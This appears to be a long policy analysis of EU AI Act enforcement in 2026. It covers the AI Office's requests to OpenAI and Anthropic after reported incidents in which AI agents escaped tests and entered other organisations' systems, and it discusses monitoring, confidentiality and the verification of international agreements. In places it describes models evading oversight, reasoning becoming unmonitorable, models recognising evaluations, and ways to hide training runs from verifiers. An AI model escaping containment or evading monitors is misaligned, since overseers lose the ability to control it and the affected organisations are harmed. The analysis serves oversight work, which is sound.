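The August letters were at most partly a response to the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic, although several news reports presented them that way. The copyright questions in them had nothing to do with the escapes. The escapes did change the Commission's tone. By mid-September its spokesman was saying that it was high time providers put their affairs in order and got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

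#### The October requests

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks. Five days later Euronews reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found them insufficient. Constantin, who relayed this for The Next Web, noted that the outlet had not verified it independently.

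Virkkunen's public statements from the same week only partly support the report. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she confirmed that the Office had sent requests on security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she named no companies. The August letters covered the same subjects, so some of the October coverage may describe those letters. However, Bloomberg's sources also date the Commission's request about the incidents to October, so a separate October letter is likely, though the Commission has not clearly confirmed it.

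The press also disagreed about what to call this step. Euronews and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* both described it as an investigation of the two companies. But the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, and it can make a request under Article 91 without suspecting a breach. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* was more careful, writing that the Commission had so far only asked for information and had found no breach. It added that nobody outside knew whether the letters were simple requests or formal decisions, a distinction that applies only to AI systems, not to models.

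#### The questions of 6 November

On Friday 6 November the Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic again. Virkkunen announced this three days later in Lisbon, and Diário de Notícias gives the fullest account of what the Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been
- what kinds of incidents had occurred in Europe
- which models had caused them
- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards

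The Commission was still missing these basic facts four months after the attack on Hugging Face. According to ECO, Virkkunen said it had received incident reports but lacked a complete picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. When a journalist asked whether the two companies had reported their incidents as the Act requires, she said yes, but the Commission had already acknowledged that OpenAI failed to report the May escape involving RubyGems.

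The companies themselves may not know about all of their incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found three in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx. A developer that has not done a similar review cannot honestly say how many incidents it has had, whatever the deadline, and it is doubtful whether the Office could order such a review under Article 91.

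The question about Europe also has a legal purpose. To apply the Act to escapes other than the one at Hugging Face, the Commission would need evidence that they affected the EU market.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an article based on the Commission spokesperson's account. According to the article, the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models, which had not yet caused any trouble, are becoming technically harder to monitor. Developers commonly look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works. If that reasoning became unreadable or stopped reflecting what the model was doing, a company could miss an escape in progress and so fail to report it.

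OpenAI and Anthropic each received two requests and replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek (2026). The requests were probably those of October and November. If the companies were answering the November questions, they took 18 days to reply. The Commission has confirmed that it has replies from both companies, but not the date.

At the scientific panel's meeting on 9 October, Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, Punto Informatico reports. No published account mentions similar questions to them. The Office may have started with the best-documented cases, or it may have written to others without announcing it. Article 91 does not cover independent evaluators in any case.

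### The planned proceedings

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

The two accounts are compatible, because officials can plan to open proceedings before deciding to do so. Officials had also received the replies only ten days earlier, if KultureGeek's date is right, and the replies could still change the plan. So as of 4 December, the Commission had not formally accused either company.

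Virkkunen had told journalists in Lisbon that the first actions are always requests for information but that investigations were also possible, and she pointed out that several American states were already investigating, according to ECO. KultureGeek reports that the Commission wants to know whether the companies adequately assessed the risks of their models' capabilities and took the measures needed to prevent such incidents.

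The pace of enforcement resembles that of the early Digital Services Act. The Commission sent X its first formal request under that law in October 2023, opened proceedings two months later, and fined the company two years after that. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic on the same timeline would end in late 2028. The facts are better documented than in X's case, partly because the companies published some of them, but the law is less settled. The companies have a serious argument that the AI Act does not cover pre-release tests.

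### The powers the Commission has not used

No fine existed by early December, and the Commission had not publicly opened the proceedings that must precede one.

The Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. Nobody has reported an order to keep a model off the European market or a request to withdraw one, and either would be difficult to hide from customers who lost access. The Commission has also not announced any binding commitments by a provider.

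An access decision would be easier to keep quiet, since only the company and the evaluators need to know about it. The evidence is therefore indirect, but all of it suggests that there has been no such decision. The Commission's statement of 4 December rules out an access decision for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had given it the most reason to test a model.

For other companies, the best evidence concerns the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which the AI Office must consult before an evaluation. Uuk's summary of the Board's 18 November meeting covers industrial policy, autonomous vehicle tests and the Board's rules of procedure, but mentions no planned evaluation. The Office could have consulted the members in writing, or the Commission could have left the item out of its public account. Still, this would be the first such evaluation, and the Commission has been quick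 to publicise its other first steps.

ENISA's negotiated testing of Claude Mythos does not count as a use of Article 92.

### Whether the AI Office is ready

The AI Office had around 125 staff in October 2026, according to the AFP article in The New Indian Express. Agence Europe reported 140 before the enforcement powers began, so the two counts may include different people. Neither count is evidence that the expansion Fortune reported in July had yet made the Office much larger.

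Only some of the Office's staff work on models. The Office also promotes innovation, supervises AI systems under the powers it gained in July, and drafts guidance such as the template for fundamental rights assessments, on which the Commission is consulting until January 2027. If a third of the staff worked on models, that would be about 42 people, little more than one for each company that received a letter in August. They would also have to read the safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports that signatories submit.

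The AI Office can probably manage to read the replies. Thirty replies of 200 pages come to 6,000 pages, which ten officials reading 50 pages a day could finish in 12 working days. Checking whether the replies are true takes far longer. Repeating Anthropic's review of 140,000 evaluation runs at one minute each would take more than 2,300 hours, or over a year of one person's work, and a minute is far too short to understand what an autonomous agent did over several hours. The Office would have to search the logs with software, check a small sample, or trust the company's account.

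The Office also needs somewhere to run tests. In September the Commission said it was building its own secure environments for examining the most advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment. It gave no completion date and would not discuss which model versions it would test. Until the environments are ready, the Office could still evaluate a model on the provider's servers, but when testing whether the model can escape, it would have to rely on the provider's own containment.

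#### The Commission's view and its critics'

Regnier maintains that the rules are "fully fit for purpose" and that Europeans can feel safe because of the EU's safeguards. According to Arab48, Virkkunen says that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, and that the law covers a model's whole life cycle. She pointed to the advice the Office gets from the scientific panel's 60 outside experts.

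Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told AFP that the law correctly anticipated the threat of agents going rogue. However, he sees gaps in its rules for research and testing, and says the Office has nowhere near enough staff for the risks it faces. He wants the Commission to guarantee the Office political backing, operational independence and technical staff so that it can enforce the law quickly. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also thinks the Office needs "far more people and technical expertise".

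In November, three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made the same point in an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell were among those who joined them. According to Uuk, the letter calls on the EU to follow up the requests with its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also argues that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

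The first four months give each side some support. The Office sent its first letters 22 days after gaining its powers, and every company that received the security questions answered. That is a better start than its small staff would suggest, and it shows that the Office can get replies from much larger companies. But requests are the easiest power to use, since the companies do most of the work. The critics' best evidence is Virkkunen's admission that the Commission learned of some incidents from newspapers, even though providers had for a year been legally required to report serious incidents.

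More staff would help with the next steps, though they would not have solved that problem if the companies themselves did not know what their agents had done. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would occupy lawyers and technical experts for months, and both companies can afford to contest every point. If the Office ordered its first evaluation at the same time, it would probably need some of the same people.

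## Confidentiality, and what the EU may share with other countries

In autumn 2026 the AI Office collected companies' accounts of how they guard their models. Its first evaluations would add more sensitive material, such as a log of a model breaking into a simulated power grid. Foreign governments would want to see some of this, as would any body checking compliance with an international agreement. The Commission may share confidential information with other countries, but only under conditions that none of its publicly known AI partnerships clearly meets.

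### What the Commission must keep secret

Article 78 of the AI Act binds the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the Act. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, they must treat what they obtain as confidential in order to protect, in particular:

- intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code
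- inspections, investigations and audits
- public and national security interests
- criminal and administrative proceedings
- classified information

KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from a German occupational-safety body, lists Article 78, on confidentiality, as taking effect at the same time as Chapter V, on general-purpose AI. The confidentiality rules therefore also cover information that companies volunteered in the year before the Commission could compel them to answer.

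Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also binds EU officials and committee members to professional secrecy, including after they leave their posts. The European Commission's implementing regulation extends this duty to the independent experts it appoints for evaluations. An evaluator from Canada, for example, could not tell the Canadian government what they had found, even years later.

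In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt* (T-198/03, 2006), the EU's lower court held that professional secrecy covers information if only a limited number of people know it, its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm, and the interests that disclosure would harm deserve protection. Unpublished model weights easily meet these conditions. A finding that a model's safeguards fail might not meet the last one, because a court might not think a company deserves protection when it hides a danger from its customers. Details of how to defeat the safeguards could still be kept secret on security grounds.

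The Commission may have to pay damages if it breaches confidentiality. Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission documents in the 1970s that led to a competition fine. Copies that the Commission passed on helped the company identify him, and a Swiss court convicted him of economic espionage. In *Adams* (145/83, 1985), the Court of Justice ordered the Commission to compensate him for half of his losses.

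Article 78(2) also lets the authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers, and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. A provider could cite the strict-necessity rule against a request for its technical documentation, even though Article 91 seems to let the Office demand that documentation without showing necessity. The Office can probably justify keeping much of what it receives for at least five years, since it may need the material to support a fine. But an international body that wanted to compare a company's training runs over decades could not rely on the Office to still have the records.

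Article 78 restricts what authorities do with information but does not excuse a provider from supplying it. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), companies can nevertheless often obstruct regulators merely by asserting that something is confidential, because the Act has no procedure for resolving such disputes. This criticism is partly out of date, because the implementing regulation has introduced a procedure for disputes over disclosure, though only for documents that the Commission obtains for formal proceedings.

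### Who may see the case file

A provider can ask to see the Commission's file only after receiving preliminary findings against it. It then gets the documents mentioned in those findings, with other companies' secrets blacked out. The unredacted file goes only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the provider has hired and named to the Commission in advance.

If the Commission accused company A of weak security and used company B's security audits as examples of good practice, A's engineers would see only redacted copies of the audits. A's law firm and an academic it had hired could read the full text, online or at the Commission's premises, but could not reveal the contents to A. They could use what they learned only in that case and in related proceedings under the Act.

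If one of these advisers takes a job with A or a competitor during the investigation or within three years of its end, the Commission must be told promptly, and the adviser must confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. The regulation does not forbid the move, and the adviser will still remember how B protects its models. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from these advisers if the likely harm from disclosure outweighs its value to the defence, as it might with working attack code.

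The Commission can require the company that supplied a document to mark its secrets, justify each claim and provide a redacted version. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything, which gives the company time to go to court, as the Court of Justice required in *AKZO Chemie* (53/85, 1986).

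These rules also affect whether foreign bodies will want to send documents to the Office. An accused provider's right of access does not extend to confidential information from national authorities "and other competent authorities", which could protect a foreign regulator's letters. But anyone who volunteers documents for proceedings agrees that the provider may get access to them under these rules. Britain's AISI tests models but does not regulate companies, so it would want to know which rule applied before it sent a test report.

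### When the Commission may share with another country

Article 78(5) lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" (countries outside the EU). It does not oblige them to share anything, so a foreign government cannot use it to demand information. It also does not require the Commission to warn the company first, but a company could argue that *AKZO Chemie* applies here too, since nobody can undo a disclosure to another state.

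The exchange has to be necessary, but the Article does not specify for what purpose. The natural reading is that it must be necessary for applying the Act. For example, if a model escaped from a test in Seoul and attacked servers in Frankfurt, regulators in both places would need each other's records. The Commission would find it harder to justify helping with a foreign case that had no link to Europe, or sending a full report when a redacted one would be enough.

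The exchange must also be "in accordance with relevant provisions of international and trade agreements". The more natural reading is that the exchange must not violate any applicable treaty, such as the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which protects trade secrets. The phrase could also mean that a treaty has to authorise the exchange. An AI agreement with its own rules on exchanging information would meet the requirement under either reading.

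The requirement that the recipient be a regulatory authority is a bigger obstacle, because it seems to exclude most of the bodies the AI Office works with. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* notes that other AI safety institutes lack the Office's regulatory authority and mainly do research, develop standards and promote international cooperation. *Looking ahead* (2025), a paper on cooperation between the Office and AISI, adds that AISI handles companies' proprietary information and that confidentiality can require the two to work separately. The Commission could try sending information to a ministry with regulatory powers instead, such as the US Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing centre and enforces export controls.

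Finally, the Commission or member state must have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality", which the Act does not define. For personal data, the Court of Justice held in *Schrems* (C-362/14, 2015) that adequate protection must be essentially equivalent to the EU's, and a court could apply the same standard here. The Brussels Times' *New EU-Brazil partnership promises secure data transfers but raises key questions* reports that the EU and Brazil recognised each other's data protection rules in January 2026. Those decisions cover only personal data, so they would not allow the Commission to send Brazil a company's trade secrets. A memorandum with no legal force would hardly be enough, because a suitable arrangement would need to bind the recipient, restrict onward sharing and address foreign freedom-of-information laws.

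The EU can share a company's confidential information with other countries much more easily if the company consents. In merger cases, companies often sign waivers so that the Commission and foreign authorities can discuss confidential evidence. An AI provider facing questions about one incident in several countries may also prefer a waiver to separate investigations. Its consent would allow the EU to share the provider's own secrets, but would not remove limits that protect the EU's security interests.

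#### An international inspectorate

An international inspectorate would not qualify to receive confidential information on the wording of Article 78(5), because it is not an authority of a third country. The Article mentions "multilateral" arrangements, but that word describes the confidentiality agreement, not the recipient. This may soon matter in practice. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) cites a POLITICO report that the EU has backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, which 20 other countries have signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

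The clearest solution would be a treaty that the EU itself joined. In *IATA* (C-344/04, 2006), the Court of Justice confirmed that the EU's international agreements prevail over its ordinary legislation. A treaty with precise rules on sharing could therefore authorise sharing that Article 78 does not, much as an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency already provides for nuclear reporting. A treaty that only the member states joined would not override the Act in this way.

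The Commission could also appoint the body's inspectors as its own experts, but they would then owe the Commission secrecy and could not report their findings to their employer.

### Whether evidence can serve another purpose

Under the Omnibus, in the European Parliament and Council's text of 8 July 2026, information that the AI Office collects about AI systems with its new powers may be used only for "the purpose of this Regulation". Articles 91 and 92, which govern models, contain no such sentence. A government that wanted access to evidence about models could argue that legislators deliberately left the Office freer to use it.

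A court would probably reject that argument. A request under Article 91 must state its purpose, and Article 78(2) requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. In *Dow Benelux*, a competition case about evidence found by chance, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use information from an inspection for purposes other than those stated in the inspection order.

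In a 1992 case about Spanish banks (C-67/91), companies had given the Commission information that Spain's competition authority wanted to use as evidence in a national case. The Court refused to allow this, but said national authorities did not have to ignore the information and could treat it as a reason to open their own investigation.

A foreign regulator that lawfully received an AI company's security audit might likewise open a case because of what it read, but it would have to collect its own evidence. The judgment would not allow the Commission to alert a body that had no right to the audit.

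### The arrangements that exist

*How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) maps the EU's AI links with twelve countries, covering infrastructure, research, commercial partnerships and government agreements. The partnerships that involve the AI Office or its parent department mostly concern expertise, and no known public text allows a company's confidential documents to be shared with partners.

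Singapore has one of the most developed arrangements with the EU. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes plans to exchange information, test general-purpose models jointly and develop benchmarks. The announcement mentions no confidentiality terms. Joint tests do not always need them, since both sides can test a published model.

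Canada and the EU have signed a memorandum of cooperation on AI, according to *EU–Canada Digital Partnership Council*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). In the *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (Government of Canada, 2025), they promised closer engagement between the AI Office and Canada's AI Safety Institute but left more detailed cooperation as a future possibility. The EU and South Korea agreed in June 2026 to conclude a cooperation arrangement on AI, according to the Council of the EU's *International summits addressing artificial intelligence*.

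Digital Watch's *EU and Japan deepen AI cooperation under new digital pact* reports that Japan and the EU committed in May 2025 to signing an administrative agreement on AI. They have since gone further in other fields. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU and Japan accelerate cooperation on AI, data, quantum and chips* describes an arrangement between the Commission and the Japanese ministry responsible for online platforms, and an earlier one with Japan's competition authority. Both could be models for cooperation on AI because they connect the Commission with Japanese regulators.

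The AI Office also belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It was one of three members that ran cybersecurity tests of AI agents in a joint exercise in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Its participation does not show that members can exchange companies' secrets.

Britain and Canada's renewed partnership of October 2026 provides for sharing sensitive material through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, according to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). The EU is not a member of the alliance.

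The EU has agreements with Britain, Canada and the United States on protecting classified information. If the Commission classified the results of a dangerous test, one of these agreements might count as the confidentiality arrangement that Article 78(5) requires. The recipient would still have to be a regulatory authority, and the Commission could not classify a trade secret merely because it was commercially valuable.

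The American government would probably also object if the Commission passed results about American models to other countries, since it has tried to limit what a close ally may test. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported in September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from Britain's AISI until US authorities had tested them. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Britain announced a reversal the next month, but its AI minister was cautious about how permanent it could be.

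### Three requests

The table applies Article 78 to three invented requests.

| | South Korea's science ministry wants a model report | A treaty body wants a conclusion without the evidence | China's internet regulator wants test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory authority of a third country | Yes | No | Yes |
| Necessity | Plausible after a shared incident | Irrelevant if the conclusion is not confidential | Hard to show |
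| Confidentiality arrangement | Cooperation arrangement agreed in principle | The treaty would have to provide one | None known |
| Likely answer | Redacted report, or full report with the company's consent | Yes, if it reveals no company's secrets | No, though a warning is possible |

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT enforces that country's AI law, so it is the kind of recipient Article 78(5) describes. Even with a suitable confidentiality arrangement, the Commission should leave out parts of the report that the ministry does not need, such as the company's development plans for the next six months. Until such an arrangement exists, the ministry could ask the company for the report directly or use any summary the company has published.

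Suppose the treaty body asks whether any model on the EU market used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. The Commission could answer "no" without relying on Article 78(5), because that would reveal no company's secret. Answering "yes" might reveal an unannounced training run if only one or two companies could have carried it out. To answer "yes", the Commission would need the company's consent or a treaty that allowed the disclosure, unless the company had already published the figure. Either answer would be only as reliable as the compute figures that providers had declared, which the treaty body could not check without the underlying evidence.

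China's Cyberspace Administration is a regulator, a condition for receiving confidential information that Britain's AISI probably does not meet, but this would not help the Chinese agency much. Attackers could use the results of cyberattack tests as instructions, so the Commission could refuse to share them on security grounds, whatever the state of relations with Beijing.

Article 78(4) preserves the authorities' existing rights to issue warnings, including across borders. The Commission could therefore warn China that a model can attack a certain type of industrial controller, without explaining how, if the warning revealed no protected information.

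## What the powers could contribute to verifying an international agreement

Even if a treaty let the Commission share everything it learned about AI companies, other governments would get only part of the information they wanted. They would want to know whether a rival was keeping its promises, but the AI Office has its powers for the narrower purpose of checking whether providers comply with the AI Act.

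No international agreement that would need such checks exists yet. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither includes any means of verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if each side were confident enough that the other was also holding back. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, expect verification to widen the range of risks on which the two countries could cooperate.

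### Five things to check

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), verification usually works by detecting violations. Punishing a violation is a separate step. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civil nuclear material, mostly leaves punishment to states and the UN Security Council. The Commission both investigates providers and fines them.

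*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checks on what a party has declared from checks for what it has left out. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) focuses on finding unauthorised training runs and data centres. Together, the two papers suggest five tasks, which the table matches to EU powers.

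| Task | EU power that helps most | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a declaration is correct | Requests for documents (Article 91) and tests of the model (Article 92) | The company supplies most of the figures, and officials cannot enter its data centres |
| Checking that it is complete | Article 91, backed by fines for incomplete answers | Questions must concern duties under the Act |
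| Checking limits on training | Notification of models above 10^25 FLOP | The Act sets no limit, and the Commission cannot stop a run |
| Checking safeguards and weight security | Tests with and without filters, and written questions about security | Officials cannot watch the security measures at work |
| Detecting undeclared work | The whistleblower tool | The Office has no power over cloud companies, chip sellers or developers outside the EU market |

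The EU's powers are more valuable because the two leading AI countries lack close equivalents. Lee and Hedlin wrote in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (October 2026) that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. In China, several agencies share responsibility for oversight. American developers must therefore give the AI Office information that federal law does not require them to give the US government.

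### Checking declarations

A declaration can be wrong about how a company trained a model or about what the model can do. The AI Office is better equipped to check the model's abilities than its training, because it can test the abilities itself under Article 92.

Confirming how the company trained the model is harder. Scher and Thiergart discuss one method, which is to re-run part of the training. The company saves copies of the model at intervals. A verifier picks one interval at random, repeats that stretch with the same code and data, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. The verifier needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets.

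The European Commission's implementing regulation lets the Commission demand source code and weights for an evaluation. It does not mention training data or copies of the model saved earlier in training, but its list of what the Commission can demand is open-ended, so the Commission could ask for them anyway. The provider might object that an earlier copy is not the model under evaluation.

The EU has an advantage in getting complete information because it can fine a provider for leaving something out. But a company can leave something out without knowing it, as Commissioner Virkkunen has acknowledged about incidents caused by companies' own agents.

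Outside records can expose such gaps. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the platform reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The AI Office could compare that record with OpenAI's account. This kind of check would rarely work for secret training runs, because they leave no victim with its own records.

### Checking limits on training

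A treaty might forbid training runs above a certain size or allow them only under licence, but the AI Act does neither. The Commission can ask a provider to keep a model off the EU market, but it cannot stop the training. A company could train a forbidden model in Texas and use it only there, which would violate the treaty without clearly violating the Act.

The notification duty comes closest to a declaration of training, and it can alert the Office long before a run ends. But the provider only has to show that the model will pass 10^25 FLOP, even if it is planning a run 100 times larger.

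Researchers who study training limits mostly propose monitoring chips. Scher and Thiergart would locate the chips, rule out data centres that could not support a large training run, and check what the others were doing. One method they consider promising is limiting the connections between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 could exchange data quickly with each other but would have only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry text to users but not the much larger volume of data that groups must exchange to train a model together.

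Inspectors would need to visit data centres to check these connections, and the AI Office cannot make such visits for models. Even if it demanded access to the servers that host a model under evaluation, that access would not extend to another data centre where the company may be training something else.

Any fixed limit also loses its effect over time. Baker and colleagues expect better chips and more efficient algorithms to make violations steadily easier. They see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences against new capabilities before they spread.

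### Checking safeguards and weight security

The EU's powers are best suited to checking safeguards. If an agreement required developers to stop their models from helping with biological weapons, the Office could test each model with and without its filters, and repeat the tests after a major update.

Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest company might recognise evaluators, for example from their internet addresses, and show them better model behaviour than its customers see. The Commission can reduce this risk by having the provider switch off its logs, though a model might still recognise a test on its own.

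Weight security matters to an agreement because inspectors cannot know who is running a stolen copy of a model or enforce limits on its use. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a closely monitored data centre, so that inspectors know about every copy in use.

The AI Office has already asked leading developers how they protect their models, and it can demand their security audits. An international inspector would also want to test the protections, for example by trying to remove a file from a secure server. Whistleblowers can partly make up for the lack of visits. Baker and colleagues consider them well suited to revealing whether most employees follow security practices that affect their daily work.

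### Detecting undeclared work

Wasil and colleagues list five ways to look for hidden AI work without the other state's permission:

- satellite images, including infrared images that show heat from computers
- records of electricity use
- customs data on chips and other equipment
- records of large payments
- reports from insiders

A state could evade these methods by putting a data centre underground or inside a power plant, where its electricity use would be harder to notice. It could also keep the project so small that few people knew about it.

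The AI Office has only one of the five, reports from insiders, which it receives through its whistleblower tool. The AI Act does not provide for rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who received $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. If an engineer reported a secret training run in Nevada, the AI Office might also have no authority over the model.

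The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive also helps a little within Europe. It requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use to a European database each year. A cluster large enough for frontier training would exceed that threshold hundreds of times over. But the figures come from the operators, data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt, and companies train most of the largest models outside Europe.

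Baker and colleagues explain that this gap matters because a party that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it, so the overall chance of catching it is roughly that of the weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of false test results but only 10% of hidden data centres. A careful cheat would hide a data centre, and better model tests would make little difference.

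The EU's powers are therefore more useful for a narrow agreement. If states promised only to test models before public release, nobody would have to search for secret training runs. Inspectors would still have to confirm that each released model was the one that passed the test.

### A training run of 10^27 FLOP

Suppose a treaty requires states to declare every training run above 10^27 FLOP. A company trains a model, Model A, on 100,000 chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 FLOP a second. On average the run uses 40% of that capacity, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. The time needed to reach the treaty threshold is:

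100,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second

10^27 ÷ (8 × 10^19) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

The run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 35 hours. If the company intends to sell Model A in the EU, it should therefore notify the Commission months before the run ends.

#### What the EU's documents could confirm

The AI Office could request the technical documentation, which would contain most of the relevant figures. The energy figure in the table assumes that each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

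| Figure | Where the Office finds it | How it could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP in total | Technical documentation | Multiply the figures below |
| 145 days | Technical documentation | Compare it with internal schedules |
| 14.5 million chip-days | Technical documentation | Divide by 145 to get the number of chips |
| About 520,000 megawatt-hours | Technical documentation | Ask the company for electricity bills |
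| 2 × 10^15 FLOP a second per chip | The chip maker's published specifications | Already independent of the company |
| 40% utilisation | An answer to an Article 91 request | Ask for training logs or re-run part of the training |

The chip's speed is the only figure that comes from outside the company, since Article 91 does not cover its electricity supplier or cloud provider. If the figures agree, the company's account is at least consistent, and it would have to falsify several documents to make a false total look right.

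Utilisation is the easiest figure to manipulate. If the company claimed 35% instead of 40%, the same chips running for the same 145 days would give 8.75 × 10^26 FLOP, and the treaty would not require a declaration. The chip-days would not change, and the energy figure would probably be too imprecise to reveal the difference. Wasil and colleagues note that coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations.

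The Office could ask for the training logs, which record how long each step took. It would have to explain why it needed them, since either total is far above the EU's own threshold. The provider's duty to keep accurate technical documentation should be reason enough.

Re-running part of the training would give stronger evidence but could cost a lot. Repeating 1% of the run takes 10^25 FLOP, an amount of training that the Commission has estimated to cost tens of millions of euros. On 1,000 chips it would take another 145 days. Repeating 0.01% on the same chips would take about 35 hours, which is more realistic, but verifiers would learn much less about the rest of the run.

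#### Why they would not reveal a second run

Suppose the company trains Model B on another 100,000 chips outside the EU at the same time. Only staff in the United States use Model B, and the company has no plans to release it. The treaty requires a declaration of this run too.

The documents about Model A would not mention Model B, because the AI Act requires documentation for each model, not for each company's computing power. The figures for Model A would also look right, because the chips, days and energy all relate to that model and are consistent with each other.

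The Office could ask the company to list every model that required notification. The company could leave out Model B because the Act arguably does not cover a model that never reaches the EU market. An honest company that followed EU law could therefore leave the treaty body with no sign of the second run.

To rule out a second run, a verifier would need to know how many chips the company controls and what it used them all for. Researchers call this compute accounting. Suppose the company has 250,000 chips, which provide 36.2 million chip-days over the 145 days. Model A used 14.5 million, leaving 21.7 million. A second run of the same size would need another 14.5 million, so the company would have to prove that it used at least 7.2 million of the remainder for something else.

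Even that might not be enough. If the second run achieved 60% utilisation, it would need only 9.6 million chip-days, so the company would have to account for at least 12.1 million. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation as an open research problem. The company could also rent chips through another firm, and those chips would not appear in its own total.

A secret training run could also be split across many data centres, for example by spreading 100,000 chips over twenty sites of 5,000 each. Training would probably be less efficient because the sites would have to exchange data over long distances, but Scher and Thiergart think distributed training may force verifiers to monitor even fairly small sites.

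### Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency

Nuclear safeguards, the checks that keep civil nuclear material out of weapons, are the closest precedent for a regional inspectorate that supplies information to an international one. The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, already ran its own safeguards when the Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members without nuclear weapons to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's *INFCIRC/193* (1973) contains the agreement that Euratom and seven of those countries made with the agency.

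#### Who inspects and who concludes

Euratom collects reports from nuclear plants, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA monthly reports of changes in stocks. Both organisations send inspectors. Under the 1973 arrangements, IAEA inspectors were to rely on observing Euratom's inspectors wherever that was sufficient. Euratom told them in advance what it planned to inspect, so they could choose which inspections to attend by statistical sampling. It also sent them its working papers from the inspections they attended and reports on the rest.

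Alongside observation, the agreement requires the IAEA to verify Euratom's findings itself, including through "independent measurements and observations". The agency can carry out other inspection work when this is essential and urgent. However, Euratom and the states must consent to each inspector it designates. If Euratom repeatedly refuses, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

The Board also draws the final conclusion. It can act without proving a diversion if the agency cannot verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material. It must first give Euratom or the state a reasonable chance to reassure it. The other parties cannot take the Board's finding to arbitration.

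#### What went wrong

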